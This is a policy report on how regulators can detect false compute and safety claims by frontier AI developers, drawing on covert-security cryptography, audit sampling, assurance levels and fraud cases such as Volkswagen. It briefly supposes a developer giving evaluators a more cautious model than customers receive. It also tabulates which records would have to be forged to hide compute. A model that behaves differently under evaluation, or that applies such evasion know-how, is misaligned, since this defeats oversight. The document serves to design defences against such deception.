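Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols for one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn other participants' secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything, and protocols that protect against it can be far slower. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a third kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies and governments, for which exposure would be embarrassing and expensive.

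Covert security guarantees honest participants at least a known probability of detecting any attempt to cheat, though an attempt may still succeed. This probability is called the deterrence factor and written ε (epsilon). The participants choose ε to suit the situation, much as a regulator might choose p.

The precise definition took Aumann and Lindell several attempts. They first considered requiring that a cheater's messages look different from an honest party's, but a difference that exists in theory may be one that nobody can find in practice. They then considered requiring that every cheating adversary be caught with probability ε. That is impossible if the adversary cheats in only one run out of a hundred, because in the other 99 there is nothing to catch. Their final definition therefore ties the chance of detection to the chance of successful cheating. It compares a real run of the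 protocol with an ideal one in which an incorruptible third party does the calculation:

Pr[honest parties identify the cheater] ≥ ε × |Pr[D(ideal) = 1] − Pr[D(real) = 1]| − μ(n)

Here D is any efficient test for telling the two runs apart, and it outputs 1 or 0. If the cheating had no effect, D cannot distinguish the runs and the difference is close to zero. A larger difference means that the cheating changed more, and detection must then be more likely. The last term, μ(n), is an error that becomes negligible as the security parameter n increases; n governs things like key length.

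This is the weakest of three versions, because it lets a cheater look at the other participants' secrets before deciding whether cheating is worth the risk. In the middle version, the cheater must decide first, but may learn the secrets even if it is caught. In the strongest version, a cheater that is caught learns nothing. These differences matter to a regulator too. Officials should collect a developer's commitments before choosing which records to inspect, because a developer that knows the choice in advance can forge only the records that won't be inspected. A developer also has more reason to lie if it can keep its early launch after officials expose the lie.

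Aumann and Lindell's main example shows that a higher ε takes more work. One participant prepares an encrypted version of a program, called a garbled circuit, for the other to run. To discourage rigging, it has to prepare two copies, and the other participant opens and inspects one at random. If one copy is rigged, the inspection finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, also describe protocols for covert adversaries as significantly more efficient than those for malicious ones.

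A verifier that cannot punish anyone needs full soundness, because a liar that fails can try again. For a regulator, soundness raises only one factor in p, the share of examined false figures that are exposed. If the AI Office examined one developer in five, exposed 95% of the false figures it examined, and obtained a fine in half of those cases, p would be 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 9.5%. Perfect detection would raise p to 10%, while examining two developers in five would raise it to 19%. A cryptographic proof could raise p further if officials could check it automatically for every developer, but mostly because more developers would be checked.

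Aumann and Lindell's definition is stricter than most regulatory checks because it requires that the protocol almost never accuse an honest participant. Otherwise, a cheater could blame the accusation on an error in the protocol. An estimate of training compute from electricity use cannot meet that standard. Officials can use such an estimate to choose whom to investigate, but they need firmer evidence before they accuse anyone.

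### Evidence that convinces a judge

Under ordinary covert security, a participant that catches another cheating may be unable to prove it to anyone else. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) gives the example of a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating. A judge cannot tell whether the company cheated or the citizen invented the record. The paper's solution, covert security with public verifiability, gives whoever detects the cheating a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate must not reveal the honest participant's secrets, and it must be impossible to forge one against an innocent party.

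They also connect the deterrence factor to money. Let U_h be what a participant gets by being honest, U_c what it gets by cheating successfully, and U_f what it gets if it is caught. Honesty is the better choice when

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

If a developer gains nothing extra by being honest, gains G by cheating and loses F if caught, this becomes ε > G/(G + F), the condition for a developer that also loses its gain on detection. Public evidence helps by making F larger. Suppose a developer could gain €30 million by cheating. If it would lose only a €10 million contract when one customer caught it, ε would have to exceed 75%. If that customer could convince the authorities to fine it €600 million, the required ε would fall to about 5%.

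Signing every message is not enough to produce such evidence. A developer might have a valid answer to question 0 but not to question 1. If the verifier asks question 1, the developer can stop responding and blame a technical fault, so the verifier suspects cheating but cannot prove it. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with signed oblivious transfer. The developer must submit signed answers to both questions, and the verifier opens one without the developer ever learning which. The developer must therefore decide whether to take part before it knows whether it will be caught. Their protocol is roughly 1/ε times slower than a semi-honest one.

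A regulator can achieve much of this by legal means. Signed documents commit a company to its answers, and officials can require records before revealing which ones they will inspect. If the company then reports that a log was lost in a crash, officials can treat the loss as a failure to comply. Aumann and Lindell also give little weight to the excuse of a crash, since participants can save their data to disk as they go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

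### How many records to check

A regulator rarely has to read everything to reach the probability it needs. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues applied this principle to cloud storage in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. In their scheme, a customer checks that a provider still has a large file by asking about randomly chosen blocks, without downloading the whole file.

For training records, divide the run into segments, such as the stretches between saved checkpoints, and let f be the share of segments whose records are false. One random check misses the lie with probability 1 − f. If officials make k independent checks, all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching it is

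1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, the probability of catching the lie is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, with 100 checks and about 95% with 300. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the run, so 300 checks are as effective on a million segments as on ten thousand.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 100 checks catch the lie | Chance that 300 checks catch the lie | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
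|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 2,995 |

Officials therefore need only a few random checks to catch a large lie. The company that stopped its safety fine-tuning after 10,000 of 100,000 examples would have to invent 90% of the records to hide this, and two random checks would have a 99% chance of finding an invented one. Small lies can be impractical to catch this way. If a developer slipped 1,000 copied test questions into a billion training documents, officials would need about three million random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching the data for the test questions would be far easier.

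The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If it does so only half the time, 100 checks have a 39% chance of catching the 1% lie, instead of 63%. More checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags one true segment in a thousand, running 300 checks on each developer will flag about a quarter of the honest ones. Officials should repeat a failed check by another method before they treat it as evidence.

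Random checks also find only lies that are in the records. A developer that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 might submit genuine logs for the declared part and leave out the rest. Every segment would be true, so officials would have no chance of catching the lie however many they checked. They would have to look outside the records to find the missing 31% of the compute.

### Secrets the regulator may see

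A zero-knowledge proof is most useful to a developer when the verifier might exploit the developer's secrets, as a competitor or a rival state could. A domestic regulator does not sell models, and its officials can lose their jobs or face legal action if they disclose what they read. The developer therefore has much less reason to hide training logs from them.

Reading the logs can also reveal problems that a proof designed to reveal only one fact would not. An official who adds up the declared operations might notice that three weeks are missing or that a job has the name of a model nobody declared. Polinsky and Shavell call enforcement "general" when one activity can uncover several kinds of violation, as when a tax auditor finds a second irregularity in the same return.

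Files can leak even when the regulator is trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. They suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, and that different auditors examine different parts of the company so that no auditor sees everything. Companies use a similar arrangement before mergers, when a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

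Staff who leave are harder to control. An official who has studied how a company mixes its training data will still know it if she takes a job with a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. They acknowledge that knowledge may spread between companies that share an auditor. Cooling-off periods help because training methods go out of date, but they make it harder to recruit experts whom AI companies would pay more.

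The model's weights are the most valuable file, and a state that kept copies from several developers would be an attractive target for spies. Officials can avoid this risk by testing the weights where they are already stored. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried such tests with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using trusted execution environments on Nvidia chips, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

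Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful where the law bars officials from seeing the files. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information, so an American developer might say it cannot lawfully show some records to a European official. A proof could also help a developer convince customers or foreign governments, which have no duty to keep its secrets.

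### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an audit can establish. The levels differ in how much the auditors see and how far they have to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
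| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of the model through a programming interface, written statements by the company, some interviews | Any deliberate concealment, undeclared training runs | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, interviews across departments | Long-running concealment, undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
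| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed logs and compute accounting, authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

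Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting company secrets and standardising methods.

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-3 needs a full account of what the company's chips did, backed by cryptographic evidence of where each log came from, and software that automatically detects undeclared training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists several of the necessary tools as unsolved problems, including proofs that a training run took place and ways to verify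 what a set of chips computed. It calls many of the tools it discusses "hypothetical and speculative". AAL-4 would add measures such as destroying sample chips to look for tampering and attacking the verification system to find its weaknesses.

The organisational obstacles are just as large. At AAL-3, a company would have to let outsiders follow its decisions for years and read its internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company would have to pay those outsiders. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and security clearances.

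A regulator can make AAL-2 more effective by adding penalties. Auditors at this level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which is a poor assumption about a developer with €30 million to gain. But if their samples and interviews give a forged safety record even a 10% chance of leading to a €600 million fine, the expected fine is €60 million and the forgery does not pay. AAL-2 cannot detect an undeclared training run, and no realistic fine will deter a lie that has almost no chance of being punished. A regulator therefore has to estimate the chance of punishment separately for each kind of false claim, and fund compute accounting before more rigorous proof of records it can already sample.

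### Objections to relying on penalties

If a developer skips a safety stage, lies about it, and its model then helps someone cause mass casualties, a fine imposed a year later will not undo the harm. Officials can partly address this by punishing the false statement before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only after the tank leaks. Punishing the act allows smaller fines, because the expected harm from an unsafe tank is less than the harm from an actual spill. The penalty also has to outweigh only the developer's gain, which may be tiny compared with the harm.

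This reply depends on the developer calculating correctly. Some will overestimate their chances of escaping punishment, and for a sufficiently dangerous model even one such mistake may be unacceptable. For claims about the safety stages of such models, officials should check the evidence before release and aim for near-certain detection. Brundage and colleagues allow that if AI becomes dangerous enough, domestic regulators may eventually need even AAL-4, which they compare to verifying arms-control treaties.

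Some companies can't pay a fine large enough to deter them. For a start-up whose maximum EU fine is €15 million, a gain of €30 million exceeds the penalty even if detection is certain. If the Commission also withdrew the model and so removed the gain, the chance of detection would have to exceed 30/45, or 67%, to deter the start-up. Polinsky and Shavell would use imprisonment only after fines have exhausted an offender's wealth, and only if the harm it prevents is large enough to justify the cost. Criminal liability for the people who sign a false statement would therefore matter most at companies with little money. It could also deter an executive at a rich company who expects to leave before the company is fined.

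Slow enforcement weakens a fine only moderately. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a €600 million fine due in five years is worth about €373 million today, and the required p rises from 5% to 8%. After ten years it is 13%. The more serious danger is that a government will not punish a company at all because it is a national champion or has powerful friends. If developers expect this, p is zero however good the evidence is. Publicly verifiable evidence would partly help, since courts, customers and authorities in other countries can act on it too. Replacing penalties with cryptography would not solve the problem, because a government unwilling to fine a company may also be unwilling to block a model's release after a failed proof.

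The last objection is that regulators lack the staff to make detection likely. Sampling reduces the work, and outside auditors can do some of it. At the lowest estimate for AAL-2, auditing ten developers would cost $10 million, which is small beside the possible fines. But auditors who depend on income from the companies they examine may be reluctant to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The regulator would still need some experts of its own to choose the samples and recognise when an auditor has missed a forged log.

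## Learn from false reports in other regulated industries

Economists measured how often auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, filed false reports for the companies that paid them, and what changed when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the waste water and smoke. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant,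 but the average plant paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480), so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

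Near the end of the study, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. The figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the opening case would also fall between 75% and 100% of its threshold.

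Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within its limit. Some still skewed their results, and 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Accreditation alone would not have achieved it either, since every auditor in the study already held the regulator's certificate.

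Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and checks would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

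The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. But almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. As the deterrence condition implies, accurate reports changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold by 30% would have little to fear from a regulator that punished only gross violations.

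About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. Making auditors honest does not produce the missing reports, so a regulator has to pursue those separately.

Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of public policy. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors.

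Inspecting plants more often achieved less. In a companion experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The paper estimates that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the officials had poor information. Random checks work well for sampling the records of one training run, but a regulator with few inspectors should use what it knows to decide which developers to visit.

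Frontier AI audits today resemble Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts and can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. They call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of audit quality, which could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But if AI companies supply most of the money, the reviewers may face the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

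### Income that somebody else reports

A regulator can also get the same information from someone else instead of relying on the company's word. Danish employers and banks, for example, report much of what people earn directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

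The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the other 5% accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion that the auditors found. The true figure for self-reported income is probably higher, because auditors can miss cash payments that left no record. After an audit or a threatening letter, people declared more self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to correct.

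A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company is much like a Danish employee, because the cloud company has a record of what the developer used, as an employer has a record of wages. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed person who reports their own income. The Danish system also works because employers gain little by understating wages, which they can deduct from their taxable profit. Some cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they serve, so they may not be as neutral as Danish employers.

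### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen deceived the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could test its cars, demand its documents and refuse to let it sell a model. From the 2009 model year, the company's diesel cars contained software that used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the official laboratory test. When the readings matched the test, the car used its full emission controls. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation. Volkswagen sold about 480,000 of these cars in the United States and fitted such software to about 11 million cars worldwide.

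The law already allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the American cars in that notice. The threat did not deter Volkswagen, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught. The cheating went undetected for more than five years because official tests took place in a laboratory on a published schedule.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by attaching portable instruments to a Jetta and a Passat and driving the cars on ordinary roads. Their study, done for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, was published in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found they still polluted too much. A year of technical correspondence failed to get an explanation from the company, which admitted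 the deception in September 2015 only after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale without one.

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. Its costs worldwide, including buying back cars and compensating owners, eventually exceeded €30 billion.

An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators a more cautious model than it gives customers. Officials could run the equivalent of a road test by questioning the model through an ordinary customer account, without warning the developer, and comparing the answers with those they get through official access.

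### What Boeing left out

Boeing deceived one part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a design change that another part had been told about. Its 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and later extended it to low speeds. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of this change in about November 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group's report left out MCAS, and so did the aircraft's manuals and training materials. Other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to the FAA officials who certify aircraft designs.

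Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The committee also criticised the FAA for letting Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, which created a conflict of interest much like the one in Gujarat.

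The deception lasted about two years. The FAA group learned of it only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The 2021 settlement cost Boeing about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty. Boeing estimated that the worldwide grounding cost it around $20 billion.

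One of the pilots had written to his colleague in 2016 that he had unknowingly lied to the regulator. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022 despite the message. Boeing had already accepted responsibility for his conduct. To catch this kind of omission sooner, officials would have had to compare what Boeing had told different parts of the FAA. An AI developer likewise answers separate questions about copyright, security and personal data, often from different authorities, and its answers may conflict.

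### Ranbaxy's test dates

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) false dates for its stability tests, which show how long a medicine remains effective. A manufacturer keeps samples under controlled conditions and tests them at fixed intervals. When an American subsidiary of Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013, the company admitted that it had tested some batches weeks or months later than it had told the FDA. It had also run many tests on the same day or within a few days, when they should have been months apart.

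The false dates were in annual reports from 2006 and 2007. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had helped investigate the company's data internally, had contacted the FDA in 2005. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy products in 2008, and the criminal case took another five years. Ranbaxy paid $500 million in all, and Thakur received about $48 million of it under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

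These records resemble the backdated training log described earlier. A test report with accurate measurements can still be false because of its date. An early fingerprint of each log would expose backdating, but not a false log written on the right day.

### Who finds out

Routine inspection uncovered none of these lies. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen, a former employee reported Ranbaxy, and the FAA learned what Boeing had concealed because an aircraft crashed. The authorities' powers still mattered afterwards in all three cases, because officials could order tests, stop sales or imports, and obtain internal messages.

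*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a broader study, also found that frauds come to light in a variety of ways. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about a sixth of the cases, auditors about a tenth, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, about 7%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed more than the Commission did. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show how many remain hidden.

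Money seems to make employees more willing to speak. In health care, where the government pays for much of the treatment and whistleblowers can claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The engineer who knows the true compute figure would usually have no such reward. The American law that provides these rewards applies to fraud involving government money, so she might qualify if a federal agency had relied on the false claim when it bought the model. The EU's whistleblower directive does not guarantee a payment.

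### Where AI training differs

The Gujarat researchers could detect false reporting because hundreds of readings clustered just below a limit. A regulator with a dozen large developers will not see such a pattern, because two or three figures just below 10^25 could easily be a coincidence. Assigning auditors at random is also harder when there are few of them. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. They add that in a market with few auditors, each has more reputation to lose, although recent American experience suggests that this does not keep reports honest without supervision.

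AI models also change much faster than factories or cars. Volkswagen sold its rigged diesels for years, so outsiders had time to test one and officials had time to check the repair. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a regulator that took as long as the EPA did with Volkswagen would be investigating a model that few people still used. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

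The engineering colleges in Gujarat could return ten days after an audit and measure the same chimney. Nobody can measure a training run again once it has finished, so officials have to work from its records or pay to repeat part of it.

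## Check the reported compute figure

The two usual estimates of training compute, one from the chips and one from the model and its data, each take a single multiplication. It is harder to check whether the inputs are true and to agree on which computation to count.

### Two multiplications

The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they ran. H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Chips never run at their peak for long because they have to wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at between 20% and 60% for language models. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates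 the compute for each period and adds the results.

The architecture estimate is shorter. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model's weights. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processed in training, counting repeats. The 6 comes from adding the operations per parameter in the two parts of a training step. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, in which the training program calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

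This formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others around it, which increases with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of moderate length, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 rather than the formula's 3.8 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, P should be the number of active parameters. An official who used all 600 billion parameters of a model that activates 40 billion per token would overstate its compute fifteenfold.

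Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware estimate as the main one for regulators. It works for any training method and keeps the model's design confidential, but it cannot separate the work of two programs that ran on the same chip at once. The architecture estimate can give a separate figure for each training stage, which matters when the law counts only some stages.

### What the European Commission counts

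Developers in the EU may use either method. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both and explains which compute to count. As a general rule, a developer checking whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Any computation that directly helped update the weights counts, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

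The developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produced, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

The Commission exempts testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. It also exempts training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, and training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. The exemption doesn't mention running these models, so the general rule probably applies to that compute. A developer that pays to have another company's model grade its training answers should therefore probably include the grading.

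The reported total is allowed to be off by up to 30%, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the error is no larger. A report of 9 × 10^24 allows for a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer in the opening case used 1.3 × 10^25, which is outside that margin. If it had reported 9.99 × 10^24, the upper limit would have been about 1.299 × 10^25, just below the true total.

A company could be tempted to use the 30% margin to report less compute than it thinks it used. The wording leaves some room for this, because the reported figure has to be accurate to within 30% but need not be the developer's most likely value. But the Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete. A developer that has finished training and read its own logs has less of an excuse for underreporting. Officials could remove that room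 by asking for the most likely value and the range around it.

The Commission also expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, adds that developers should estimate compute before pre-training starts. Officials can compare this early estimate with the final one and ask about any change in method.

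These rules appear to be unchanged in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the 2025 threshold for general-purpose models, and its second date matches the original publication date except for the year. The amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 kept the original timetable for the rules on these models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company could still defend a lower total by arguing that the Commission counts too much compute.

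### The dispute over what to leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published narrower counting rules in May 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that the Forum recommended counting only end-to-end training. The rules would leave out discarded branches, which are stretches of training that the developer abandoned, and recomputation, which means repeating calculations to avoid storing their results. They would also let the method vary with the context.

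The best argument for a narrow count is that lawmakers use compute as a proxy for a model's capability. An abandoned branch contributes nothing to the final weights. If it counted, a clumsy team would report a higher total than a skilled one for an identical model. Erben and colleagues, who started from the Forum's guidance, would also exclude discarded branches and failed experiments. They would exclude reusable synthetic data too, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell which documents were written by a model, and by which one. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data as something that counts.

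Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so training the discarded versions is part of finding the one they keep. They also expect companies to move work into whatever category the rules exempt. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from. DeepSeek's paper said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was narrow but not false, though a regulator that accepted such a figure would still have had a poor idea of what the model took to build.

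In its rules, the Commission agrees with Casper and colleagues on synthetic data, including data that is discarded, and with the Forum on recomputation. Its exemption for a parent model's training would have let DeepSeek leave out R1's training compute.

Casper and colleagues propose two exemptions of their own. The first covers open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the compute used to make them may be unknown. A developer could abuse this by openly releasing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released within, for example, the previous six months. The second covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a developer near the threshold might cut back on safety work to stay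 below it.

Erben and colleagues oppose the safety exemption because training that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and officials would have to decide which purpose each step served. Compute figures support their position for now. Supervised fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3 405B, and at that ratio exempting the safety part would rarely move a model across the threshold. But the exemption would let every developer classify other work as safety training.

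Whichever definition a regulator adopts, it can ask for an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption, which Casper and colleagues also propose. The developer would first give the project's total compute and then list each deduction. If a model was below 10^25 only because of a 4 × 10^24 deduction for "failed experiments", officials could see this and ask for the checkpoints. If the final model began from a checkpoint that one of those experiments produced, the developer should not have deducted that experiment as failed.

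### The figures for one published model

Few developers publish the inputs for both estimates. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from July 2024 and is far behind today's best models, but the arithmetic has not changed. According to Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

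Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips. With 16,384 chips, the number Meta used, that is about 78 days of continuous running. The Commission's annex uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H100. Meta reported utilisation of between 38% and 43% in different configurations. At 40%, the hardware estimate is

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

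The second estimate is 16% higher than the first. Part of the difference is work that the short formula omits. Chip-hours also accumulate while a program restarts after a failure, and the total may include some later training. The two estimates would agree exactly if average utilisation over all those hours were about 35%.

Even the lower estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold, so an official would not need to choose between the two. For a model near the threshold, the same 16% difference could determine whether the developer had to notify the Commission.

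### Other records that would have to change

Suppose another developer trains an identical model and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To make both estimates agree with that figure, the developer has to change several other numbers. In the table, it reports the true parameter count, because officials with access to the weights could count the parameters themselves, and still claims 40% utilisation.

| Record | True value | Value that fits the false report |
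|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 6.3 million |
| Training time on 16,384 chips | 78 days | 16 days |
| Electricity for the chips alone, at 700 watts each | 21.6 gigawatt-hours | 4.4 gigawatt-hours |
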